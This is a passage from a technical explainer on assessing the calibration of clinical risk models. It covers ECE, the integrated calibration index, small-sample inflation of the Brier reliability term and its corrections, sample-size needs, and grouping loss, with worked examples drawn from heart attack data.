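The method assumes that the event never becomes less frequent as the predicted risk rises. If the frequency does fall over part of the range, perhaps because doctors treat the highest-risk patients more intensively, the fitted curve is flat there and misses the fall. The previous section described a model that predicts 60% for the 600 patients at lowest risk and 5% for the 100 at highest risk. Murphy's reliability and resolution terms for it are 0.198 and 0.018. Isotonic regression pools all 1,000 patients at 15%, which gives a reliability term of 0.180 and a resolution term of 0. The isotonic version seems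 fairer for clinical use, because a doctor who followed this model's ranking would gain nothing from the resolution in Murphy's version.

In simulations with calibrated forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that isotonic regression estimated the calibration curve more accurately than binning at every sample size. The only exception was that very few bins did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat.

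Researchers also use isotonic regression to recalibrate models. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the recalibrated risks have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, so researchers can test the calibration only on new patients.

### Absolute and squared calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the same bins as the reliability term but averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones:

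ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |p̄ₖ − fₖ|.

For the 1,000 patients in the previous section, with predicted risks of 5%, 20% and 60%, ECE is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The reliability term was 0.0030, and its square root is 5.5 percentage points. The 20% and 60% groups each account for half of ECE, but the 60% group accounts for three quarters of the reliability term.

Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score's reliability term can rank models differently. A model that is 5 percentage points off for every patient has an ECE of 0.05 and a reliability term of 0.0025. A model that is 25 percentage points off for a tenth of the patients and correct for the rest has a lower ECE, 0.025, but a higher reliability term, 0.00625. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) notes that a calibration error equals the reliability term only if it measures distance in the same way as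 the score. ECE uses the absolute gap, which neither the Brier score nor cross-entropy uses, so subtracting ECE from either score doesn't leave a meaningful remainder.

Many machine-learning papers calculate ECE from the probability of the model's top class, as the triage study did. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can hide errors that matter to doctors. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 10%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 80% and a true risk of 70%. The model overestimates everyone's risk by 10 percentage points. The top class is "no event" for the first half, and it is correct for 90% of them. For the second half it is "event", which is correct for 70%. The top class therefore has a predicted probability of 80% for every patient and is correct for 80% of patients overall, so this version of ECE is 0.

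The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between the predicted risk and a smooth curve fitted to the observed outcomes. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics for quantifying the calibration*, define it along with the median gap (E50), the 90th percentile (E90) and the largest gap (Emax). They tested four models that predict death within 30 days on 6,932 heart attack patients.

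| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

The random forest had the best Emax and the worst ICI, but only its disadvantage on ICI was clearly larger than chance would explain. Emax can come from a part of the range with very few patients, and it is less stable than ICI. For the plain logistic model, the 95% interval for Emax ran from 0.083 to 0.452, and switching to another version of the smoother lowered Emax from 0.238 to 0.158 but ICI only from 0.014 to 0.013.

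All four models also failed the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events in groups of patients. The average error was only 1 to 3 percentage points, but the test gives a p-value, which doesn't measure the size of the error.

Replacing the smooth curve in ICI with bins turns it into an ECE. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, did this with 100 bins to save computing time, but did not call the result an ECE.

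The estimated calibration index (ECI) averages the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and a smooth calibration curve, so it estimates the Brier reliability term. Its scale varies: some papers report the mean squared gap itself, some divide it by the value for a prevalence-only forecast, and *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* uses a scale from 0 to 100. According to that paper, models with an ECI as small as 1.67 may be poorly calibrated. An ECI of 1.67 on this scale is a mean squared gap of 0.0167, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 percentage points.

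### From mean to strong calibration

Other summaries do not test the whole calibration curve. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration, each implying the ones before it.

| Level | What must be correct | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk | Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept |
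| Weak | The average and the spread of the risks | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | The frequency at every predicted risk | Calibration plot, reliability term, ECE, ICI, ECI |
| Strong | The frequency for every combination of predictor values | None in full; plots for subgroups test part of it |

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks, so a value above 1 means that the model underestimates risk on average. The intercept a and slope b come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predicted risk:

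log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of p.

The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means that the predicted risks are too extreme, and a higher slope means that they are too close together. To measure mean calibration, the evaluator fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative one means that the model overestimates risk.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients in Europe and the United States, and other researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high and too extreme. An intercept of −1.04 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 26%.

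A perfect intercept and slope don't guarantee moderate calibration. Suppose a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90% for three equally large groups, and the observed frequencies are 15%, 40% and 95%. The differences between observed and predicted risk are +5, −10 and +5 points, which average to zero. They also leave the slope unchanged, because the differences in the two outer groups have the same size and direction. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, yet the model's predictions are 10 points too high for a third of the patients. Its reliability term is 0.005 and its ECE is 0.067.

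The reliability term measures moderate calibration only if the predictions are grouped finely enough. With one bin, it is the squared difference between the average predicted risk and the prevalence. This is the last term of the Yates formula, and it measures only mean calibration.

Strong calibration is unachievable in practice because it requires a correct risk estimate for every kind of patient. Van Calster and colleagues advise researchers to aim for moderate calibration and warn that pursuing strong calibration encourages overly complex models.

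### What one number leaves out

The reliability term, ECE, ICI and ECI all discard the direction of the error. If a model predicts a 20% risk for every patient, the reliability term is 0.01 whether the outcome occurs in 10% or 30% of them. Overestimating the risk leads to unnecessary treatment, while underestimating it leads to missed cases.

*A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, a study of hospital patients with schizophrenia, includes two models with similar ECEs, 0.099 and 0.118, and widely overlapping intervals. Their calibration slopes were 0.65 and 2.69, so the first model's predicted risks were too extreme and the second's were not extreme enough. Ignoring the intercepts, a predicted risk of 80% should have been about 71% for the first model and 98% for the second.

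An average can also hide a large error in a small group. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, which covered some 92% of the patients, but when it predicted a risk of 30%, the observed risk was only about 20%. Even if the remaining 8% of patients all had errors of 10 percentage points, they would add only 0.0008 to the reliability term and 0.008 to ECE. The researchers point out that these patients would count as very high risk at the lower cut-offs anyway. The error would still matter to a patient who was told 30% instead of 20% while deciding whether to have an invasive test.

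A calibration error also doesn't show whether recalibration made a model worse in other ways. Resin re-examined a method that recalibrates image classifiers with bins. On one set of images with ten classes, the method cut the average reliability term by a factor of seven, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, because the bins removed much of the classifiers' resolution. Isotonic regression more than halved the reliability term and barely changed the Brier score or accuracy.

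A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows where a model overestimates or underestimates risk. It plots observed frequency against predicted risk, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Where points lie above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk, as the ovarian tumour model did across almost its whole range. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) consider the plot, with confidence intervals, the main tool for assessing calibration. A histogram of predicted risks underneath shows how many patients each part of the curve represents.

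## What small samples do to the reliability term

If the evaluator fixes the groups in advance, chance in a small validation sample raises the estimated reliability term on average, which makes the model look worse calibrated than it is. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a term above 0 in nearly every sample. A small sample can also give a term that is too low, through luck or through choices in the analysis.

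### Why the term is too high on average

Take a group of nₖ patients with predicted risk pₖ and true risk qₖ. Their observed frequency fₖ equals qₖ on average, but it varies between samples with a variance of qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. The expected squared gap between predicted risk and observed frequency is therefore

(pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ.

The reliability term weights each group by nₖ/n, where n is the total number of patients. In the second part, nₖ cancels:

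expected term = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − qₖ)² + (1/n) Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first sum is the true reliability term and the second is the contribution of chance. For a perfectly calibrated model, only the second sum remains. This is the noise floor, the average calibration error measured for such a model in a sample of that size. It falls as the number of patients grows and rises with the number of groups, because each group adds at most 0.25/n.

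Suppose a model gives risks of 5%, 20% and 60% to groups that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the patients, and all three risks are correct. The sum of p(1 − p) over the groups is 0.0475 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4475, so the noise floor is 0.00045 with 1,000 patients and 0.0045 with 100. The earlier example had the same predicted risks and a reliability term of 0.0030, which is lower than the term a model with correct risks would have on average with 100 patients.

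The table compares the perfect model with a faulty one that makes the same predictions when the true risks are 5%, 25% and 45%. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Patients | Perfect model (true term 0) | Faulty model (true term 0.0030) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0045 (0.0040) | 0.0078 (0.0068) |
| 1,000 | 0.00045 (0.0004) | 0.0035 (0.0017) |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 (0.00004) | 0.0030 (0.0005) |

In samples of 100 patients, the perfect model's reliability term averages 0.0045, and the faulty model's term is lower than that in 39% of samples. With 1,000 patients, the faulty model's term falls below the perfect model's average in fewer than 1% of samples.

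The Brier score is right on average, so errors in the other two terms must offset the error in the reliability term. For the perfect model with 100 patients, the expected resolution is 0.0305 instead of 0.0270, and the expected uncertainty is 0.1265 instead of 0.1275. The expected Brier score is 0.1005 either way. A small sample therefore tends to make this model look worse calibrated and more informative than it is.

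Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, note that the resolution term can also be too low. If group sizes vary between samples, its average error is roughly [Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ) − π(1 − π)]/n, where π is the prevalence. This is negative for a model that separates patients almost perfectly, for example into two equal groups with risks of 1% and 99%, but few medical models come close to that.

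The inflated reliability term also exaggerates how much recalibration could improve the score. Subtracting it from the perfect model's score leaves 0.0960, but no forecast based on the same groups can have an expected score below 0.1005. Bröcker gives a general warning about this in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011).

For cross-entropy, the formula for the inflation is even simpler. Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi (2026) report Bröcker's result in *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods*, a paper on forensic DNA evidence. For a model with K different predicted risks and n patients, the reliability term is too high by K/(2n) nats on average, and the resolution term by (K − 1)/(2n). The values of the risks don't matter because the factor 1/(q(1 − q)) in the log score's penalty for a small error cancels the q(1 − q) in the variance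 of the observed frequency. With three groups, the reliability term is too high by 0.0015 nats for 1,000 patients and 0.015 for 100, compared with 0.0068 for the miscalibration in the earlier example. The formula is an approximation and becomes poor when a group is expected to contain only one or two events.

### Absolute errors and the heart attack data

Chance also inflates measures that average absolute gaps, such as the integrated calibration index (ICI). In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi and colleagues attribute this to folding. Suppose the true calibration curve is 1 percentage point above the diagonal at some predicted risk. Estimates of that gap from different samples fall on both sides of zero, and taking absolute values folds the negative ones onto the positive side. In their illustration, the absolute estimates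 then average 2.5 points. Where the true gap is 4.5 points, few estimates fall below zero, and the average is 4.7 points.

If the true gap is zero and its estimate has a standard error of σ, the estimated gap has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many patients only halve this noise floor. The noise floor of the squared reliability term falls to a quarter.

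Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the effect in data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. Of the 40,830 patients, 7.0% died within 30 days. They set aside 32,000 patients for validation and used the rest to fit two logistic regressions with seven predictors. One was fitted to all 8,830 remaining patients and the other to a random 500 of them. They kept both models fixed and calculated the ICI in validation samples of four sizes. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, in units of 0.001. The corrected values come from Global Inversion, which is explained below.

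| Validation patients | Large-sample model, raw | Large-sample model, corrected | Small-sample model, raw | Small-sample model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

The large-sample model's raw ICI fell from 13.0 to 4.4 as the number of test patients grew, although the model and the pool of patients stayed the same. At 500 patients the noise floor was 12.0, so a perfectly calibrated model could have shown nearly as much apparent miscalibration. The inflation also made the two models look more alike. The small-sample model's ICI was 3.6 times the other's with all 32,000 patients, but only 1.5 times with 500.

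Single studies can vary widely around these averages. The standard error for the large-sample model at 500 patients was 0.8, which over 100 repetitions implies a standard deviation of about 8 for one study. The corrected value varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of about 9 around an average of 6.7. A sample of 500 heart attack patients contains about 35 deaths, which is too few for any correction to make up for.

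The researchers knew the true ICI in their simulations because they created the patients from a known formula. They tested either that formula or a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 other patients. In most scenarios, the regression lacked a curved term or an interaction. They used between 250 and 4,000 validation patients and ran each scenario 1,000 times. When the model was the true formula, the average raw ICI with a loess curve was 24.5 per thousand, and Global Inversion reduced it to 8.3. The 90th percentile of the error (E90) fell from 46.2 to 15.0.

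The correction improved the accuracy of single estimates much less when the model was miscalibrated. The average bias fell from 8.7 to 2.4 per thousand, but the average distance between estimate and truth fell only from 12.7 to 12.4. With another type of smooth curve, the correction increased this distance by 10%. Correcting an ICI is therefore most useful when the true miscalibration is small, which is also when an evaluator is most likely to reject a good model by mistake.

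### Comparing subgroups of unequal size

Medical researchers often check calibration separately for women and men or for different ethnic groups. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend these comparisons as part of a fairness check. The smaller group has a higher noise floor. With the heart attack figures, a hospital with 2,000 patients in one group and 500 in the other should expect raw ICIs of about 7 and 13 per thousand, even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

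The model may also actually be less well calibrated for small groups. A group that is rare in the validation data was probably rare in the development data too, so the model had less data from which to estimate its risks. Small-sample bias and worse calibration both predict a higher ICI in the smaller group, which makes them hard to tell apart. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a published comparison in which the largest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

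A simple check is to draw many random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller one, and calculate the ICI in each. If the smaller group's ICI lies well within their range, the difference could be due to sample size. The check is harder to interpret when prevalence differs between the groups, because prevalence also affects the noise.

### How the term can be falsely low

Although small samples inflate the estimated reliability term on average, the estimate can still be too low in a particular sample. Suppose ten patients have a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 45%. There is a 16% chance that exactly six of them will have the event, in which case the group adds nothing to the estimated term even though its prediction is 15 percentage points too high. For the faulty model in the first table, the estimate averages 0.0078 across samples of 100 patients, compared with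 a true value of 0.0030, but it falls below the true value in 27% of those samples.

With small samples, evaluators have a reason to use few or coarse groups, which can hide errors in a sample of any size. With 100 patients, merging the faulty model's three groups into one reduces the noise floor from 0.0045 to about 0.001, but it also reduces the true term from 0.0030 to 0 because the errors cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes the opposite risk. Once the bins are fine enough to reveal an error, splitting them further makes a test less likely to detect it. For small errors, a test with four times as many bins needs about twice as many patients to have the same chance of detection.

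Recalibrating a model can reduce the reliability term to exactly 0 in the sample used for recalibration without making the model better. Suppose an evaluator recalibrates the faulty model on 100 patients by replacing each group's predicted risk with its observed frequency. Each new prediction includes the chance error in that frequency, so the expected term on new patients is 0.4825/100 = 0.0048, which is worse than the original model's 0.0030. This method improves calibration on average only with more than about 160 patients. Adjusting just the intercept, or the intercept and slope, would usually need fewer. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado similarly warn that recalibrating on the data used to train the model can make its calibration look too good.

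Choosing the lowest of several estimates has the same effect. If 20 models as faulty as this one were each tested on a different set of 100 patients, each model would have about a 5% chance of an estimated term below 0.001, a third of the true value. The chance of at least one such estimate would be 62%. It would be lower if all the models were tested on the same patients, because their results would tend to rise and fall together. An evaluator who tries several ways of grouping the patients and reports the lowest term also benefits from chance. Testing the chosen model on new patients, with a method fixed beforehand, removes this advantage.

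A non-significant calibration test in a small sample is also weak evidence that a model is well calibrated. Suppose an evaluator rejects calibration only if the reliability term is above the 95th percentile for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 patients, that threshold is about 0.012. The faulty model would pass this test in 80% of samples, although its predictions are 15 percentage points too high for the patients at highest risk.

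### Subtracting the expected noise

Since the average inflation is (1/n) Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ), an evaluator can estimate it from the observed frequencies and subtract it. Ferro and Fricker proposed this correction, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes in a form equivalent to

corrected reliability = reliability − (1/n) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1).

The factor nₖ/(nₖ − 1) corrects for fₖ(1 − fₖ) being slightly too small on average. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the correction subtracts 0.0005 and leaves 0.0025. Similar formulas correct resolution and uncertainty, and the corrected terms still add up to the same total.

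The correction cannot remove all bias. Variation within a group cannot be estimated from one patient, so the sum has to omit groups of that size. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition of the Brier score is free of bias.

Siegert tested the correction on simulated forecasts with six possible risks and 250 outcomes. The true reliability term was 0.034. Over 100 trials, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected estimate was too low by 0.0012. With only 100 trials, the corrected estimate's error could be due to chance. Both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the correction hardly changed how far a typical estimate was from the true value.

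The correction can still make a large difference when the model is well calibrated. Siegert also scored ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal normal. With ten bins and about 3,650 days, the correction more than halved the reliability term, from 0.0009 to 0.0004. The standard deviation was also about 0.0004, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

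A corrected term can be negative, which is impossible for a true squared error. Many evaluators would replace a negative value with 0, but that makes the average too high again. For the faulty model with 100 patients, the corrected term is 0 or less in 43% of samples, and a reader who saw only "0" could easily conclude that the model was perfectly calibrated. Reporting the negative value with its standard error avoids this.

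For the ICI, subtracting the noise floor would remove too much, because noise and true error do not simply add up when the evaluator takes absolute values. Global Inversion instead asks how large the true errors would have to be to produce the observed ICI on average. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a smooth calibration curve and record its gap from the diagonal, and the standard error of that gap, at each patient's predicted risk.
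2. Multiply all the gaps by the same number k, between 0 and 1, and calculate the average absolute gap that would result if these were the true gaps and the estimates had the recorded standard errors.
3. Find the k for which this average equals the observed ICI, and multiply the observed ICI by k.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues give an example with 248 people, in which the raw ICI was 0.055 and the noise floor was 0.043. The method's solution was k = 0.68, which gave a corrected ICI of 0.038. Subtracting the noise floor from the raw ICI would have given 0.012. The method returns 0 if the raw ICI is at or below the noise floor.

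Global Inversion assumes that the true calibration curve has the same shape as the estimated one but lies closer to the diagonal. In the simulations, it overcorrected somewhat when the miscalibration was moderate or large. The researchers also tested versions that correct each point separately, but these left more bias when the model was the true formula and barely improved E90. Global Inversion needs only the fitted curve and its standard errors, and the researchers have published a short R function for it.

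### Cross-fitting

Another remedy is to estimate the calibration curve on some patients and test it on others. In cross-fitting, the evaluator divides the sample into, say, five parts, fits a recalibration to four of them and measures how much it improves the Brier score in the fifth. Each part serves once as the test set, and the average improvement is the estimated reliability term.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is on average no higher than the true term, whatever recalibration method the evaluator uses. The average shortfall equals the expected squared error of the recalibrated predictions. For the faulty model with 100 patients, each recalibration uses 80 patients. If it adopts the observed frequencies, its expected squared error is 0.4825/80 = 0.0060, so the cross-fitted term averages 0.0030 − 0.0060 = −0.0030. With 1,000 patients it averages 0.0024.

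Another form of cross-fitting has the opposite bias. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating the calibration curve on separate data and then averaging the divergence between the predictions and this curve. Chance error in the curve then adds to the gap. For the faulty model with 100 patients, this version averages 0.0030 + 0.0060 = 0.0090, compared with 0.0078 for the ordinary estimate. Researchers who report a cross-fitted calibration error should state which version they used.

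Berta and colleagues tested their method on the predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers, with between 915 and 10,177 test cases each. To know the true calibration error, they used another model to assign a frequency to every predicted probability and drew new outcomes from those frequencies. Their estimator recovered a median of 37% of the true squared error and 84% of the true absolute error. The absolute error is easier to estimate this way because the recalibration only has to identify whether each prediction is too high or too low. Most methods that fitted and tested the curve on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-fitted methods.

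The estimator recovered only 37% of the squared error, but it tied with one of its own variants as the most accurate of those tested for that quantity. Many of the classifiers were nearly calibrated, which is the hardest case for any method. A clearly positive cross-fitted term is good evidence of miscalibration, but a term near 0 is much weaker evidence of calibration because the method tends to err toward 0.

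### Bootstrap intervals near zero

Evaluators usually calculate an interval for the estimate by bootstrapping, which works well for the Brier score. For the reliability term, however, resampling adds random variation to observed frequencies that already differ from the true risks by chance. With 100 patients, the perfect model's estimated term averages 0.0045, but the term averages about 0.009 in bootstrap samples.

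The bootstrap interval for an ICI can never include 0, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, because every bootstrap sample gives a positive ICI. A reader who looks for 0 in the interval, as one would for a difference between two treatments, will always conclude that the model is miscalibrated.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose applying the correction in each bootstrap sample. Global Inversion can return exactly 0, so if at least 2.5% of the corrected values are 0, the 95% interval starts at 0. They have not tested how often such intervals contain the true value. In the meantime, a calibration plot with a confidence band is safer, since the band can lie on both sides of the diagonal. Riley and colleagues recommend including one in every external validation.

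### Simulating the study

Evaluators can also use simulation to estimate how large the reliability term would be by chance alone in their own sample. They keep each patient's predicted risk and draw a new outcome with that probability, which makes the model perfectly calibrated for the simulated data. They then calculate the reliability term exactly as in the real study and repeat the process, say, 1,000 times. The average is the noise floor, and the spread shows the range of values that a perfectly calibrated model could produce. This works for any method of estimating the term, including smooth curves and isotonic regression, to which the simple formula for fixed groups does not apply.

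A second simulation draws the outcomes from risks that differ from the predictions by the smallest amount that would matter to doctors. If the reliability term from the real data is lower than nearly all the simulated terms, the study is evidence against miscalibration of that kind and size. The table gives the results for the three-group model, taking the faulty model's miscalibration as the smallest that matters. The figures for 1,000 patients are approximate.

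| | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Value that a perfect model exceeds 5% of the time | 0.012 | 0.0013 |
| How often the faulty model exceeds it | 20% | 93% |
| Value that the faulty model falls below 5% of the time | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| How often a perfect model falls below it | 9% | 92% |

With 100 patients, a reliability term of 0.005 would be unsurprising for either model, so the study can't distinguish them. Even a perfect model would rarely get a term low enough to rule out the faulty one with 100 patients, though it usually would with 1,000.

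This approach requires evaluators to specify the miscalibration in advance. A reliability term of 0.0030 could mean an error of 5.5 percentage points for every patient or one of 17 points for a tenth of them, and a sample that can detect one pattern may miss the other. Evaluators should therefore simulate several patterns, including overestimates and underestimates near the risks at which doctors change treatment.

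### How many patients a validation needs

The noise floor gives a rough minimum sample size. To lower the floor to a tenth of the faulty model's reliability term of 0.0030, the three-group example needs 0.4475/0.0003, or about 1,500 patients, of whom about 225 would have the event. More groups would require more patients.

This is close to an older rule of thumb, cited by Van Calster and colleagues in their 2019 article on calibration, which suggests at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Meeting that minimum does not guarantee an accurate ICI. In the heart attack data, where 7% of patients died, 200 deaths require about 2,900 patients. The large-sample model's raw ICI was 7.1 per thousand with 2,000 patients and 4.8 with 8,000, so at 2,900 it would probably still have been well above the 4.4 found with 32,000.

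Riley and colleagues advise choosing a sample large enough to estimate performance precisely. In 2021, Riley and several co-authors had proposed calculating the sample size separately for each performance measure, from how wide a confidence interval the researchers will accept. Their example was a model for mechanical heart valve failure, which they expected in 1.8% of patients. The calculation gave a minimum of 9,835 patients, about 177 of them with valve failure. The calibration slope determined this number, and they expected it to do so in many other studies.

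Measuring even the simplest kind of calibration precisely takes more patients than many studies have. The logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio has a standard error of about √[(1 − π)/(nπ)], where nπ is the expected number of events. With 500 heart attack patients and 35 deaths, this is 0.16, so a model whose average prediction is exactly right could appear to be off by 30%. Narrowing the 95% interval to about 10% either way requires about 360 deaths, or about 5,100 patients at the same death rate.

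These calculations concern the average risk, the slope or a few fixed groups. A full calibration curve needs more patients, especially at high predicted risks, where data are often sparse. If no larger sample is available, the evaluator can still report the reliability term, but should report the noise floor and the number of events alongside it.

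## What a low reliability term leaves open

If the reliability term is close to 0 in a validation study so large that chance no longer matters, patients with the same predicted risk have the event about as often as the model predicts. An individual patient's prediction can still be far from their true risk, because the term shrinks small errors by squaring them and does not measure differences in true risk between patients who share a prediction.

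### Small errors in small risks

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a risk of 2%. The Brier score's reliability term is (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001, which looks negligible even though the predicted risk is twice the actual rate.

The square root of the reliability term gives the typical error on the probability scale. Here it is 0.01, or 1 percentage point, which is 100% of the 1% prevalence. The table shows the same error at three prevalences, with the reliability term of cross-entropy for comparison.

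| Prevalence | Risk given to everyone | Reliability, Brier | Root ÷ prevalence | Reliability, log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.0031 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.0001 | 3% | 0.0002 |

The Brier term is the same in all three rows, although few doctors would care about the error in the last row. The log term is 13 times larger in the first row than in the last, so it gives some warning of the error in the first.

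The heart attack data in the previous section show why the comparison with prevalence is useful. The small-sample model's average absolute error of about 1.6 percentage points sounds small, but only 7.0% of the patients died, so it was nearly a quarter of the average risk. For the large-sample model, it was about 6%. (These errors are already in percentage points, so they need no square root.)

Comparing the square root of the reliability term with the prevalence is only a rough check if risks vary widely. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 2% and half have 18%, so the prevalence is 10%. A model predicts 4% for the low-risk half and the correct 18% for the others. Its reliability term is 0.0002, and the square root is 1.4 percentage points, or 14% of the prevalence, even though the predicted risk is twice the true risk for half the patients. To rule this out, an evaluator has to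 compare the error with the predicted risk in each part of the range.

### Grouping loss

A correct average can also hide large differences between patients. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which half the patients have a true risk of 90%, half have a true risk of 10%, and the model predicts 50% for all of them. Half of them have the event, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its reliability term is 0, even though each prediction is 40 percentage points away from the patient's true risk.

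The remaining error is the grouping loss, the mean squared difference between each patient's true risk and the average true risk of patients with the same prediction. In the example, every patient's true risk is 40 percentage points from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

The Brier score contains this loss alongside the reliability term. For a patient with true risk q and predicted risk p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Let c be the average true risk among all patients given the prediction p, and write p − q as (p − c) + (c − q). Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(p − c)(c − q), which averages to zero because c is the average of q in that group. This leaves

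expected Brier score = mean of (p − c)² + mean of (c − q)² + mean of q(1 − q).

The expected score is the sum of reliability, grouping loss and the randomness of the outcomes themselves. In the example, the expected Brier score is 0 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the expected cross-entropy is 0 + 0.368 + 0.325 = 0.693 nats. Grouping loss makes up more than half of the total in both cases.

Grouping loss and chance make up the refinement loss, which is uncertainty minus resolution in Murphy's identity. The 50% forecast has a resolution of 0, while a model that gave everyone their true risk would have a resolution of 0.16. Grouping loss is therefore the resolution a model could have achieved with the available information but did not.

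The chance term depends on which patient information is used. Suppose a new blood test showed that half of the patients at 10% have a risk of 0% and the other half 20%. The average of q(1 − q) in that group would fall from 0.09 to 0.08. The old model's grouping loss, measured against the richer information, would rise by the same 0.01, although its predictions and score would not have changed.

### What recalibration can change

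Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, because patients who shared a prediction before still share one afterwards. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this on simulated data, where they knew the true risks. Recalibration brought the reliability term close to zero for three models and left grouping loss almost unchanged. Adding a second predictor substantially reduced grouping loss, and rounding the predictions to a few values increased it.

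Recalibration may not improve the score on real data. The same researchers fitted a recalibration curve on one part of a non-medical dataset, a set of German credit records, and tested it on another part. Recalibration lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63. The forest's Brier score stayed at 0.17, so its log loss probably rose because a few recalibrated probabilities very close to 0% or 100% turned out to be wrong.

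Combining models can reduce grouping loss, sometimes at the expense of calibration. In another of their examples, two models each give a risk of either 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. If both models give 25%, the event never happens. If both give 75%, it always happens, and if they disagree it happens half the time. Each model is perfectly calibrated, but the average of the two is not, because the event never happens when the average is 25%. The scores follow from these figures:

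| Forecast | Reliability | Grouping loss | Chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.1875 |
| Average of the two | 0.0313 | 0 | 0.1250 | 0.1563 |

Someone who chose the forecast with the lowest reliability term would reject the average, which has the better Brier score. Recalibrating the average, so that 25% becomes 0% and 75% becomes 100%, would lower its Brier score further, to 0.125, but a similar recalibration would not help either model alone.

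### Estimating grouping loss

Researchers can only approximate grouping loss, because it depends on true risks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest fitting a flexible reference model to all the available patient information and using its predictions in place of the true risks. The estimate is the mean squared difference between these predictions and the recalibrated predictions of the model under test.

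Random errors in the reference model's predictions add to the squared differences and inflate the estimated grouping loss. If the reference model misses the same information as the model under test, the estimate will be too small.

A minimum for the grouping loss is easier to get. The evaluator can take patients with the same predicted risk, divide them by something known beforehand, such as age, and compare the event rate in each part. The variance between the parts can't exceed the variance of the true risks. If the older half of the patients at 50% had the event 70% of the time and the younger half 30%, the grouping loss would be at least 0.2² = 0.04. In the example it is 0.16, so the minimum can be far below the true value. Small samples also inflate the differences between the parts, for the same reason they inflate the reliability term.

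A competing model that uses the same information can also give a lower limit on grouping loss. No model can have an expected score below the chance term, so if the competing model scores better than the recalibrated version of the model under test, the tested model's grouping loss is at least the difference between those two scores.

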